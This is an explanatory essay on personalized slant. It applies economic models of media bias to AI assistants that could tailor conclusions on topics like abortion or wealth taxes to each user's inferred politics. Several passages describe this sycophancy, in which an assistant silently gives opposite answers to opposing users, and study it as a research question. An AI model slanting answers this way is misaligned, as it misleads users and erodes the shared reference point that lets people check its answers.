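# Personalized slant when one AI system can tailor its answers to each user

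## What slant is, and why an assistant can vary it by user

Personalized slant occurs when an AI assistant presents the same evidence differently to different people, depending on what each of them already believes. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions in conversation using a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from very large collections of writing. Economists developed a theory of slant for newspapers and television before such products existed. Much of it also applies to AI assistants, except for its usual assumption that everyone in an audience receives the same report.

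In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) wrote scripts for users who ask an assistant, after some small talk, whether abortion should be legal. Two of these users begin by saying, in the same words, that an election is coming and they have to decide how to vote. One then says that life starts at conception and that abortion is murder. The other says that the decision belongs to a woman and her doctor and that the government has no business in it. Both then type the same question, "So should abortion be legal?"

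An assistant that tailors its answers might tell the first user that the law should forbid abortion except where the mother's life is in danger, and tell the second that it should be legal in nearly all cases. On Timoneda's scale from 0 (illegal without exception) to 10 (legal in all cases), these answers would score roughly 1 and 9. An assistant that doesn't tailor would take the same position with both users. That position could be a compromise that scores 5, with abortion legal up to some point in pregnancy and under conditions, or it could be a 9. The first user might well call a 9 biased, but the answer would not depend on who was asking. Timoneda points out that averages can mislead here. A 1 and a 9 average to 5, so pooling the answers would make the tailoring assistant look moderate. An assistant can also tailor by answering one user and declining to answer the other.

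### Slant

In early December 2003, three news outlets reported a battle between American troops and Iraqi fighters in the city of Samarra. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) compares their openings. Fox News described one of the deadliest firefights since the fall of Saddam Hussein, in which US forces killed at least 54 Iraqis while fighting off ambushes on their convoys. The New York Times reported that American commanders vowed the killing of as many as 54 insurgents would serve as a lesson, but that Iraqis disputed the toll and expected anger against America to rise. Al Jazeera's English website wrote that the US military claimed 54 dead but that commanders admitted they had no proof, and that the only corpses at Samarra's hospital were civilians', including those of two elderly Iranian visitors and a child.

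The three outlets worked from the same facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro trace the difference to omission, choice of words, and the credibility each story gives to its main source. The Fox opening doesn't mention civilians or any dispute. The dead are "Iraqis" in one story and "insurgents" in another. Fox reports the figure of 54 as a fact, the Times as an upper estimate, and Al Jazeera as an unsupported claim by an interested party. Slant, then, is a choice of facts, emphasis or wording that makes the same evidence point more towards one conclusion.

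On this definition, a slanted report can consist entirely of true sentences, so checking each sentence may not reveal the slant. The definition also measures slant against the evidence, not the midpoint between two political camps. An assistant that tells a climate sceptic that human activity is the main cause of global warming has not slanted its answer, even if the sceptic dislikes it. It would slant its answers if it understated the evidence to the sceptic and overstated it to someone else.

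Gentzkow and Shapiro use a simpler model, in which a source receives a signal that one of two things is true and reports one or the other, so slant becomes plain misreporting. They defend this simplification by arguing that selective emphasis also conveys what the source believes is true. Al Jazeera's opening, for example, implies that the attack harmed civilians, even if no sentence says so. The defence seems sound for the direction of slant, but the simple model doesn't capture its degree, since an answer can nudge a reader slightly without leaving out any important fact. For that reason, they add an extension in which the source has several pieces of evidence and chooses which to print.

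### Priors, updating and reputation

A source might slant towards what its audience already believes because people enjoy agreement and pay for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this slant without assuming that people enjoy agreement, using three ideas from probability theory.

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before hearing a report about it. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising that probability afterwards. The more likely the report would be if the claim were true, compared with if it were false, the more belief in the claim should rise. A source's reputation is the probability a user gives to its being high quality. A single report changes both probabilities, because a person learns about both the world and the speaker from a surprising report. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thought this very unlikely will suspect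 the paper of poor information or poor judgement. *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the theory from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, uses the example of a report of Elvis in Central Park.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 70 percent chance of being true and the source has a 50 percent chance of being high-quality, which in this theory means that it always reports the truth. Otherwise the source is normal, which means its evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and we assume for now that it reports that evidence honestly. Out of 100 such claims, the reader expects a high-quality source to affirm 70 and a normal source to affirm 62, made up of 56 of the 70 true claims and 6 of the 30 false ones. If the source affirms the claim, the chance that it is high-quality is therefore 70 out of 132, so its reputation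 rises from 50 to 53 percent. If it denies the claim, the chance is 30 out of 68, so its reputation falls to 44 percent.

The denial cuts the reader's belief in the claim from 70 percent to about 21. The reader is largely persuaded but still thinks somewhat less of the source that reported it. This is rational, because only normal sources make mistakes, and a mistake is more likely to contradict a well-founded belief than to agree with it.

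For a reader who thinks the claim is 30 percent likely to be true, the effects reverse. A denial raises the source's reputation to 53 percent, and an affirmation lowers it to 44. For a reader at exactly 50 percent, neither report changes the source's reputation. The same honest report can therefore raise a source's reputation with one reader and lower it with another before anyone knows whether the report is true.

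Later evidence can overturn these judgements. Chicago Booth notes that a surprising report that proves correct raises confidence in its source, but many stories are never clearly confirmed or refuted, and readers then judge them largely by their prior beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30 percent of American conservatives said that they could believe all or most of what Fox News reports, against fewer than 15 percent of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were more than 35 percent of liberals and fewer than 20 percent of conservatives. The survey fits the theory but does not prove it, because people who simply like to hear their own views would give similar answers. The two explanations differ only in what would make the slant go away.

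### Newspaper, feed and assistant

A newspaper's editors can lean towards the beliefs of their readers, but readers who disagree with one another still get the same text. Broadcasters can vary their slant a little by audience. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe how, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, CNN displayed an American flag prominently on its domestic channel, while its international channel quickly dropped the flag. Each version still went out to a very large public, and anyone with access to both channels could compare them.

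A social media feed goes further and chooses items for each person. Two users of the same service may see hardly any of the same items on a given morning. But the feed selects from items that people have already written, and each one keeps its author and wording wherever it appears. A user can forward an article to a friend who never saw it, and the two can argue about the same words.

An assistant writes its text when the user asks for it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) write that earlier personalization mainly chose which existing content a person would see, whereas a language model can adapt the content itself. The number of versions has no practical limit, because the assistant has to write an answer for every user anyway. It also usually writes in private. Timoneda observes that a person who receives a balanced answer cannot know that somebody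 else received a partisan one, since the difference is visible only when their conversations are compared. Timoneda treats the newspaper as the limiting case of the assistant, in which the text is the same for every reader.

To vary its slant by user, an assistant needs clues to what the user thinks, and ordinary conversation contains many. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues sort these identity cues into three kinds. Users choose between contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They build premises into their questions, for example that immigration strains public services or helps the economy grow. They also mention facts about themselves, sometimes stating their politics outright and sometimes giving only their age, education or race. A stored profile or a memory of earlier conversations can supply the same information without the user typing it again.

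These cues work in different ways. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes an opinion that the user states from a label that describes the user. An assistant can move towards a stated opinion simply by repeating it. To react to a label, it must first infer the user's views from a stereotype, which can be wrong. A retired farmer who favours open borders might then get answers slanted towards views he does not hold.

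Assistants can guess a user's politics from a conversation. The users in Timoneda's scripts never name a party, and at the end of the abortion conversations they ask the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). xAI's Grok placed the strongly conservative users at 0.06 on average and the strongly liberal ones at 9.78. Anthropic's Claude gave a number in only 80 of 250 conversations, and its averages were less extreme, at 3.83 and 7.93. An assistant has to guess correctly to tailor its slant to a user, but a correct guess isn't evidence of tailoring, because the assistant may still answer everyone the same way.

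### Tailoring the form and tailoring the conclusion

Most tailoring is harmless, and much of it is the reason to have an assistant. A schoolchild and an accountant who ask how a wealth tax works should get different vocabulary and amounts of detail, and someone who asks in Spanish should get an answer in Spanish. These differences are not slant as long as the answers support the same conclusion to the same degree.

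OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a sample answer to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The answer gives the case in favour, which is fairness and revenue for health care, schools and infrastructure. It then gives the case against, which is weaker investment and the flight of capital to other countries, and closes by saying that the decision means weighing these considerations. An assistant could add the example of a local clinic for a nurse and of a payroll for the owner of a small firm. If it kept both sides of the argument for each user, it would be tailoring only the form. If it instead gave a user who favours the tax only the case for it, and a user who opposes the tax only the case against, the two answers would support opposite conclusions, even though every remaining sentence came from the balanced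 original. The Samarra stories were slanted by the same kind of omission, but here one source would produce both versions.

A rough test is to swap the users' answers. If each user would take the same view of the evidence from the other's answer as from their own, the tailoring changed only the form. The test does not settle every case, because examples can themselves persuade. A nurse who reads about a clinic may end up slightly more in favour of the tax than if she had read about a payroll. One has to judge doubtful cases by what the answer leads the user to believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro use the same criterion for news when they say that the information conveyed matters, "not the form the communication takes".

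OpenAI's written policy draws a similar line. The *Model Spec* states that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not differ with the question's phrasing. If the user volunteers an opinion, the assistant may acknowledge it or empathize, but it should not change its stance solely to agree. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of objectivity with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants. The *Model Spec* also allows the assistant to keep to a user's perspective after the user says they are tired of hearing both sides. The resulting answers are one-sided, but the user asked for them and knows what they are. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) raises the harder case, in which models "silently personalize their answers" once they can infer something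 about the user.

Abortion and taxation are awkward examples because the economic theory deals with claims that are true or false. No later discovery will show that abortion should be legal the way a body count can show who was right about Samarra. But arguments over values often rely on factual claims, such as what a ban does to maternal deaths or what a tax does to investment, and the theory applies to those. For the value judgement itself, "conclusion" can only mean the position that the answer recommends.

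### Two questions

Researchers who study language models use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. The term describes a behaviour but does not explain what a company gains from it. The reputation argument suggests a possible gain, which raises the question of whether the freedom to tailor answers strengthens the pull towards confirmation, or reporting what the user already believes regardless of the evidence. The answer is not obvious. Newspapers also confirm their readers' beliefs, so tailored answers have to be compared with a common report, one text for the whole audience, rather than with an ideal source that never slants.

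The other question is whether people lose a shared reference point when each of them reads text that was written for them alone and that nobody else sees. Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare Fox News, the Times and Al Jazeera because all three had published their coverage. Readers could make the same comparison, and could at least agree on what each outlet had written. Personalized answers might weaken that shared reference point even if no single answer were badly slanted. Answers that strongly confirm users' views might do only limited damage to it if users kept comparing the answers they received.

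## Why a source gains reputation by agreeing with its audience

The reputation argument assumes that readers want only the truth and that the source wants them to think it accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that even such a source will often report what its readers already believe when its evidence points the other way. They circulated the argument as a working paper in 2005 and published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006. The simplest version has a single source and an audience whose members all hold the same prior. Extensions add audiences that disagree among themselves and rival outlets that can expose an error.

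### One source, one prior

A claim is either true or false. Every reader favours the claim, giving it a probability θ above one half of being true. Each reader must make a choice that benefits them only if it matches the truth, which may be as small as which side to take in an argument with friends. The report is useful to readers only for making this choice.

With probability λ the source is high-quality, and so always truthful. A normal source has evidence that is right with probability π, between one half and one, and can misreport that evidence. Only the source knows which kind it is. Gentzkow and Shapiro also require π to be larger than θ, so that the evidence is strong enough to change a reader's mind.

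The source sees its evidence and publishes a report, and readers act on it. With probability μ, they then receive feedback that reveals the truth. Finally, they revise their opinion of the source. The source's payoff, which represents future sales, rises with each reader's opinion because a reader who thinks better of the source will pay more for its next report. Readers pay for the current report before they see it, so its content can affect only later income.

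News companies spend money on accuracy and fear losing their reputation for it. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite an estimate by the president of NBC News that covering the war in Afghanistan would cost each network about a million dollars a week, a tenth of its weekly spending. They also point to CBS's apologies in 2004, after it emerged that documents behind a story on President Bush's National Guard service might be forgeries. Such cases make the assumed motive believable, but they don't show how strong it is compared with the wishes of owners or advertisers, which the model leaves out.

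The running example still uses 0.7 for the readers' prior (θ) and 0.8 for the accuracy of a normal source's evidence (π), but lowers the chance that the source is high-quality (λ) from 50 to 20 percent.

### Why agreement is a sign of quality

The arithmetic by which an honest source gained from agreeing with its readers holds in general. Readers expect a high-quality source to affirm the claim with probability θ, and an honest normal source to affirm it with probability θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π). Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

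(2θ − 1)(1 − π).

This is positive whenever readers lean towards the claim (θ above one half) and normal sources make mistakes (π below one), so agreement is then a small sign of quality.

With the earlier probabilities of 0.70 and 0.62 but λ at 0.2, the source's reputation after it affirms the claim is (0.2 × 0.70) / (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.62) = 0.220. After a denial it is (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.165. With a weaker prior of 0.6, these figures would be 0.211 and 0.185, so the reward for agreement shrinks as readers become less sure of the claim.

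The result extends beyond yes-or-no reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in their *Supplemental Appendix to “Media Bias and Reputation”*, allow any set of possible reports, provided that a high-quality source's reports always separate truth from falsehood more sharply than a low-quality source's do. They prove that, among readers of the same report, those who more strongly favour the claim it supports will think better of the source, even when readers know that the source slants.

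### Slant when nobody can check

With no feedback (μ = 0), a normal source whose evidence indicates that the claim is false would still affirm it every time if its readers expected honesty. Its reputation would be 0.220 if it affirmed the claim and 0.165 if it reported what it found.

Readers who understood this would stop expecting honesty. If normal sources always affirmed the claim, only a high-quality source would deny it, so a denial would raise a source's reputation to 1 and an affirmation would lower it to 0.149. Every normal source would then want to deny the claim. So neither constant honesty nor constant affirmation can last once readers correctly anticipate what the source does.

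What can last is a state in which both reports earn the same reputation, so that a normal source has nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. For that, a normal source must affirm the claim exactly as often as a high-quality one, with probability 0.70. Honest reporting gets it to 0.62. The missing 0.08 has to come from occasions when its evidence is contrary, which have probability 0.38, and 0.08 divided by 0.38 is 0.21. In general, a normal source misreports contrary evidence with probability

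(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

The numerator is the gap between the two kinds of source under honesty, and the denominator is the probability of contrary evidence. The value 0.21 can be read as the share of unwelcome findings that an outlet reverses over many stories, rather than as a literal coin toss on each one. At that share, readers' suspicion just offsets the advantage of agreeing with them.

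λ does not appear in the formula. A source that readers think almost certainly normal would slant as much as one they think quite likely to be excellent, because what matters is only how the two kinds of report compare.

In this equilibrium, agreeing with readers doesn't raise a source's reputation. Both kinds of source affirm the claim 70 percent of the time, so the report no longer helps readers tell them apart, and the source's reputation stays at 0.200 whichever way it reports. The source still slants its reports because if it were honest and readers came to expect that, agreeing would raise its reputation again, and it would be tempted to slant. A source can therefore have this incentive even if its reputation doesn't rise when it agrees with its readers.

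Readers still lose information. Out of 100 such claims, a normal source will have contrary evidence on 38, of which 24 are false and 14 are true. It reports 8 of the 38 as confirmations. About 5 of those would have been correct denials, and about 3 would have been mistaken denials that the slant happens to correct. The normal source's reports are now correct about 78 percent of the time instead of 80. A reader who follows the report without knowing which kind of source wrote it will be right 82 percent of the time instead of 84, compared with 70 percent with no report. She knows about the slant and discounts for it, so a confirmation raises her belief in the claim to 87 percent, whereas one from an honest source would have raised it to 92. But she still cannot tell which confirmations conceal contrary evidence.

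These losses are modest because the readers are so shrewd. If readers kept expecting honesty however the source behaved, a normal source would confirm their belief every time. The 21 percent therefore applies to readers with exactly the right amount of suspicion, and more trusting readers would get more slant.

The model also allows other outcomes when there is no feedback. A normal source could ignore its evidence and affirm 70 percent of claims at random, and readers could not tell the difference. Gentzkow and Shapiro select the most informative equilibrium because it is the one that remains when readers have even a slight chance of learning the truth. Their other simplification, that a high-quality source is always honest, matters less. In the supplement, they let that source choose its reports too, and it is still honest in the only equilibrium that survives small disturbances, apart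 from equilibria in which both kinds of source make the same report whatever they know. Gentzkow and Shapiro set these last cases aside because such reports would be worthless to readers, but they do not show that a market could never end up there.

### What later evidence changes

Feedback makes misreporting risky. A high-quality source is never wrong, so a reader who learns that a report was false knows that the source is normal, and the source's reputation drops to zero. If the report turns out to be true, and readers had expected the source to report honestly, its reputation rises from 0.2 to 0.238.

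Suppose that the source's payoff is simply its reputation and that it had no view about the claim before looking at its evidence. After contrary evidence, it assigns an 80 percent probability to the claim being false. If the truth is certain to come out, its expected reputation is 0.8 × 0.238, or 0.190, from denying the claim and 0.2 × 0.238, or 0.048, from affirming it, so honesty is better by 0.143. If the truth never comes out, affirming the claim gives 0.220 and denying it gives 0.165, so affirming is better by 0.055. Honesty therefore gives the higher expected reputation once the chance that the truth comes out reaches 28 percent.

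When the chance of feedback is smaller, the source still slants less than it would with no feedback. The table gives the model's solution for three audiences, using the same π and λ as the example.

| Readers' prior (θ) | Contrary evidence misreported, no feedback | Contrary evidence misreported, 10% chance of feedback | Chance of feedback at which slant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% | 3% | 15% |
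| 0.70 | 21% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 21% | 34% |

Gentzkow and Shapiro show in Proposition 1 that, for any chance of feedback (μ) between zero and one, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which a normal source always reports confirming evidence truthfully and misreports contrary evidence with some probability below one. Where there is any slant, it increases with the strength of the audience's prior belief (θ) and decreases with μ, reaching zero at some value of μ below one. Slant also disappears as the normal source's accuracy (π) approaches one, because a source that is almost never wrong has no need to imitate a better one.

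The thresholds in the table assume that the source has no prior view. A source that shared its readers' prior of 0.7 would be only 63 percent sure that the claim was false after seeing contrary evidence. It would see less risk of the truth exposing a slanted report, so keeping it honest would take a 47 percent chance of feedback. A source that shares its audience's views is therefore harder to keep honest, even though it too cares only about its reputation.

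Rare feedback also restores some of the reward for agreement. When one report in ten is later checked against evidence, an unchecked report leaves the source with a reputation of about 0.206 if it agreed with the readers and 0.187 if it didn't. This difference has to remain because it compensates the source for the risk of being caught.

The supplement has a more natural model of an editor's work than random misreporting. In it, the evidence varies in strength, and the source must report it as a yes or a no. The source denies the favoured claim only if the evidence against it passes a certain threshold, and reports weaker contrary evidence as confirmation. The threshold is higher when readers hold a firmer prior and lower when feedback is more likely. The slant therefore affects doubtful cases, where an editor could most easily defend either report.

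### A promise the source cannot keep

Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that a source whose readers want the truth would make more money if it could commit to honesty, because readers would pay more for reports they knew to be free of slant. But readers pay before the source decides what to print, so by then only its future reputation is at stake. A normal source that promised honesty would break the promise the first time it found something unwelcome, and readers foresee this and pay less from the start.

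Proposition 2 shows that if an outside rule forced the source to report its evidence truthfully, readers would be no worse off and the source would be strictly better off, provided that λ is small and the slant does not vanish as λ approaches zero. Without feedback, the second condition always holds for θ above one half, because the amount of slant doesn't depend on λ. By continuity, it also holds when feedback is rare enough.

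The condition on λ is needed because honesty lowers a normal source's expected reputation. Honest reports are a better guide to quality, so normal sources lose the reputation that high-quality sources gain. When readers think a source is very unlikely to be high-quality, no report can change their opinion much, so this loss is small compared with the extra money they will pay for honest reports. In the running example without feedback, honesty would lower the expected reputation of a normal source that shares its readers' prior only from 0.200 to 0.199. Whether the source gained overall would depend on how much of its income came from future reputation.

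The proposition doesn't include a way to enforce such a rule. A regulator would have to know the source's private evidence to catch a misreport, and could then publish that evidence instead. The result is more useful as a diagnosis. It shows that slant can persist even when every party would prefer to eliminate it, so the existence of slanted news doesn't prove that anyone wants it.

### The evidence from news

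Gentzkow and Shapiro support the model with several kinds of evidence for different steps in its argument. Evidence on how priors affect trust comes from a 2002 Pew Research Center survey, in which conservatives trusted Fox News more than liberals did and public radio less. The supplement proves this comparison between readers. But the same pattern could also appear when slant earns a source no extra credit from its own followers. If Fox slants for an audience with a prior of 0.7 in the running example, a confirming report leaves its reputation with that audience at 0.200 but lowers it to about 0.13 with someone whose prior is 0.3. The respondents also chose what they watched, and the survey did not ask what they believed beforehand.

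A second test, in the supplement, has the same difficulty. It uses the 2002 Gallup Poll of the Islamic World, for which Gallup interviewed about 10,000 people in nine countries and asked those in every country except Iran about the quality of CNN's coverage. The poll could not measure what people thought of the United States before they first saw CNN, so Gentzkow and Shapiro used the importance of religion in a respondent's life as a stand-in. More religious respondents liked the United States less and rated CNN lower. But the association is very weak. When the importance of religion was one standard deviation higher, CNN's rating was about 5 percent of a standard deviation lower. The respondents may also have watched different programmes.

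Newspaper endorsements and editorials provide other evidence. Before the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush received almost 90 percent of newspaper endorsements in the poorest quarter of states, where he won nearly 60 percent of the two-party vote. In the richest quarter, he received less than 55 percent of endorsements and a little over 40 percent of the vote. Jessie Daniel Ames wrote in 1938 that newspaper editors in the American South opposed mob violence as individuals, but that their papers depended for revenue on the goodwill of people who did not oppose it, and their editorials almost always condoned lynching. These editors were plainly following their readers, but it is hard to see their editorials as an attempt to seem well informed. Fear of offending customers explains them at least as well.

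More distinctively, the model predicts that slant will be rare where the truth comes out quickly. People have strong prior beliefs about the weather, and they will be suspicious of a forecaster who predicts snow in New Mexico in July. But she can safely make the forecast if she believes it, because everyone will know by the next day whether she was right. In the studies that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, when forecasters gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained about 20 percent of the time.

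Weather forecasts also differ from political news in that people use them to decide what to do the next day, and may want accuracy for that reason alone. So Gentzkow and Shapiro turned to American football, where feelings run high, little is at stake for most readers, and the result is soon known. They compared the New York Times sports editors' predictions for the 1994 to 2000 seasons with the betting odds, expecting that a newspaper that wanted to please its readers would favour New York's two teams. The editors picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often, and showed no general favouritism towards New York. Boston Globe columnists leaned somewhat towards the local Patriots between 1983 and 1994, but treated many other teams about as well.

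The football data are evidence against the idea that newspapers always tell readers what they would like to hear. But the data come from only two newspapers, and a local fan may want a sober prediction even while hoping for a win. Also, readers' priors in the reputation model are what they expect to happen rather than what they hope for, and many Jets supporters presumably expected the Jets to lose.

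The reputation explanation can also be checked against analysts' forecasts of company earnings. These forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and several studies found that the optimism shrinks as the announcement of the actual figures approaches. The optimism is also greater for small companies and companies with volatile earnings, where it is harder to tell whether a wrong forecast was slanted. Terence Lim, who reported the pattern for small and volatile companies in 2001, argued that analysts flatter a company's managers to get information from them, and that this helps most where public information is poor. Gentzkow and Shapiro offer reputation as an alternative explanation but do not claim to have ruled out Lim's.

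### Readers who enjoy agreement

A simpler account of slant is that people like to hear that they are right. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004) built a model on this assumption in *The Market for News*. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper could run the story under a headline about growing fears of recession, while another could present the rise as a sign that a turnaround is near.

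In their model a newspaper receives a figure d, adds a slant s, and reports n = d + s. Readers hold a belief b about what the figure should be. A reader's satisfaction is

ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P,

where ū is the basic value of reading the news and P is the price of the paper. The term with χ is the reader's dislike of slant as such, and the term with φ is the discomfort of news that conflicts with her belief. A newspaper with no competitor earns most by making the reader as satisfied as possible and charging for it. It therefore chooses the slant at which a little more would cost as much in the first term as it gained in the second, which is s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ). The report is then a weighted average of the figure and the belief. If readers expect the economy to grow by 3 percent, the data show 1 percent, and the two dislikes are equally strong, the paper will convey growth of 2 percent.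 If φ is zero, so that readers want only information, the slant disappears.

Both theories predict news that leans towards its audience, but they differ on whether the audience is getting what it wants. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper announces its slant before anyone buys, and readers knowingly choose it and pay extra for it. A rule that enforced honesty would take away something these readers value, whereas Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers would lose nothing. One could still object to slant that readers enjoy, because it leaves them misinformed as voters, but one could not claim that everyone involved would welcome its removal.

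Much of the familiar evidence fits both theories. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), people judged studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, and rated the studies that supported their own view as more convincing and better done. Mullainathan and Shleifer cite the experiment as evidence that readers resist unwelcome news. Gentzkow and Shapiro also cite it, but point out that someone with no such resistance who applied Bayes' rule would give the same ratings.

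The weather and football evidence shows that the prospect of being found out restrains slant, but not whether that slant comes from reputation or from taste. Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model never learn whether the news was right, yet the model could still explain why feedback matters. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that the cost of slanting could equally fall on the newspaper, for instance as damage to its reputation. If quick exposure raises that cost, their model also predicts accurate weather reports.

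The theories differ more sharply on competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an independent rival can reveal the truth and so acts as a form of feedback. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's, competition for readers who share a belief lowers the price of news but leaves the slant in place. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined local television in 58 American markets during the month before the 2000 election and measured how unequally stations divided speaking time between Bush and Al Gore. Each additional station with local news was associated with a fall in this inequality of about a third of a standard deviation, and the result held after controlling for region, population and income. This favours the reputation theory, but markets with more stations may differ in other ways. Equal time is also a questionable measure of slant if slant means departing from the evidence, because a station could give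 both candidates equal time and still mislead its viewers about each of them.

A more direct test would remove readers' uncertainty about quality. Researchers could let people choose among sources whose accuracy an outsider had verified and published. If the reputation theory is right, people would no longer need agreement to judge accuracy, and they would choose the more accurate source whether or not its reports matched their views. People with a taste for confirmation would still prefer the source that agreed with them, and the amount of accuracy they gave up for it would measure the strength of that taste.

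Such an experiment would need careful design, because there is a third reason to prefer a like-minded source. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) call it delegation in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the theory. A busy reader who sees only a summary, such as an editorial endorsement, lets the source decide for her, so she is best served by one that requires as strong a case as she would. Someone who would support a new dam only if the case for it were overwhelming has little use for a newspaper that endorses every dam with a decent case. She prefers a more sceptical newspaper even if she doesn't enjoy its scepticism or think it better informed. Delegation can explain why people want sources that select and summarize information as they would, but Gentzkow and colleagues show that it gives them no reason to want misreporting, which only makes a source less useful. An experiment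 using complete, plain factual reports would therefore leave reputation and taste as the explanations to compare.

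## How a mixed audience restrains a source that must give everyone the same report

The readers in the running example all lean the same way, but most real audiences include people who disagree. Later in their paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro divide the audience into two equally sized camps with opposite priors. One camp gives the claim a probability θ of being true and the other gives it 1 − θ, so with θ at 0.7, as before, the first thinks the claim 70 percent likely and the second 30 percent. The source starts with no view either way.

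### Two equal camps

Suppose both camps read the same source and expect it to be honest. If it affirms the claim, its reputation rises from 0.200 to 0.220 among readers who favour the claim and falls to 0.165 among those who doubt it. If it denies the claim, the two figures swap. Its average reputation is about 0.192 either way, so it gains nothing by misreporting its evidence.

When readers are split into two equal camps, slanting a report no longer improves the source's expected reputation, but only feedback gives the source a reason to be honest. If the truth could never come out, a normal source with contrary evidence would be indifferent between an honest report and a misreport. Any chance above zero that the truth will come out makes honesty the better choice, whereas that chance had to reach 28 percent when all the readers favoured the claim. At a 10 percent chance, the source can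 expect a reputation about 0.014 higher from an honest report than from a misreport.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also show that slant cannot last in front of such an audience. If readers expected honesty, affirming and denying the claim would be equally good for the source's reputation. Suppose they instead suspected that the source sometimes affirmed the claim against its evidence. Both camps would then think less of it after an affirmation and more of it after a denial. The source would therefore prefer to deny the claim whenever its evidence allowed, and the suspected slant would disappear. The same reasoning rules out slant in the other direction.

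An honest source of this kind reports what its evidence supports rather than aiming for the midpoint between the camps. Each report hurts its reputation somewhat with one camp or the other, so over many claims it will disappoint each camp some of the time.

### Two outlets and three outcomes

Readers can usually choose what they read, so Gentzkow and Shapiro add a second outlet. Each person can read only one outlet and picks the one more likely to lead her to the right choice. If the outlets are equally useful, she picks at random. In Proposition 5, they find three kinds of equilibrium.

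In the segmented equilibrium, each camp follows its own outlet, so each outlet slants exactly as a lone source with that like-minded audience would. In the running example without feedback, a reader who favours the claim expects to be right 82 percent of the time if she follows the outlet that slants towards it, and 76 percent if she follows the other one. Slant towards the claim does most of its harm when the claim is false, and she thinks that unlikely. She therefore chooses the outlet that slants towards the claim even though she wants only the truth. If both outlets were honest, readers in both camps would expect to be right 84 percent of the time, but no reader can reach that figure by switching outlets, and neither outlet can credibly promise to stop slanting.

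In the second outcome, which Gentzkow and Shapiro call an effective monopoly, everyone reads the same outlet. Half its readers come from each camp, so it reports honestly. The other outlet misreports some of its evidence, so readers have no reason to switch to it. Because it has no readers, nothing it prints can affect its reputation. This is a rather unrealistic picture of a market, since an outlet with no readers has no particular reason to keep misreporting or to stay open.

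In the honest equilibrium, both outlets report what they find, and each camp of readers splits evenly between them. Each outlet then has a balanced audience, which keeps it honest, and readers have no reason to prefer either outlet.

Gentzkow and Shapiro set aside the case in which everyone in one camp reads the same outlet while the other camp is split between the two, because it could arise only by coincidence. The outlet read by both camps would have two readers from the first camp for every one from the second. A single rate of misreporting would have to make the second camp indifferent between the outlets and also make that outlet indifferent between its own two reports.

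The two honest outcomes are always possible, and the segmented one is possible whenever an outlet with a like-minded audience would slant. The proposition doesn't predict which outcome a market will reach. The same readers and two companies can therefore produce honest or slanted news, depending on how the readers sort themselves. More feedback reduces slant in the segmented market and eventually ends it.

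Mullainathan and Shleifer also predict segmentation on divisive topics, but they derive it from the assumption that readers enjoy news that agrees with them. In their model, newspapers slant towards opposite extremes, partly because two similar papers would have to compete on price. Someone who read all the papers could still piece together an unbiased account. In both theories, the effect of disagreement among readers depends on whether those readers share an outlet.

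### When one camp is larger

Few audiences split exactly in half. Gentzkow and Shapiro don't work out how much a source would slant towards a majority, so the formula and figures that follow extend their model and are not their results. The extension assumes that the source's payoff is its average reputation, that both camps are equally sure of their views, and, at first, that readers expect honesty.

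Let w be the share of readers in the larger camp. Let D be the gap between a source's reputation with one reader after agreeing with her and its reputation after contradicting her. In the running example, D is 0.220 − 0.165, or 0.055. By reporting what the majority believes, the source is better off by D with a share w of its readers and worse off by D with the remaining 1 − w. If the truth never comes out, the pull towards the majority is therefore

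wD − (1 − w)D = (2w − 1)D.

The pull is zero when the camps are equal (w = 0.5) and 0.055 when the audience is unanimous (w = 1). With a 60 percent majority, it is 0.011, a fifth of the pull of a unanimous audience.

Once readers take slant into account, the source misreports at the rate that leaves it indifferent between its two reports, as it did with a single camp. The table gives that rate and how likely feedback must be to keep the source honest.

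| Majority's share (w) | Pull towards the majority | Evidence against the majority's view misreported, no feedback | Chance of feedback at which slant ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | None needed |
| 0.6 | 0.011 | 4% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.033 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.055 | 21% | 28% |

A substantial minority therefore protects the majority as well as itself. If 40 percent of readers disagree with the rest, the source misreports 4 percent of unwelcome evidence instead of 21 percent.

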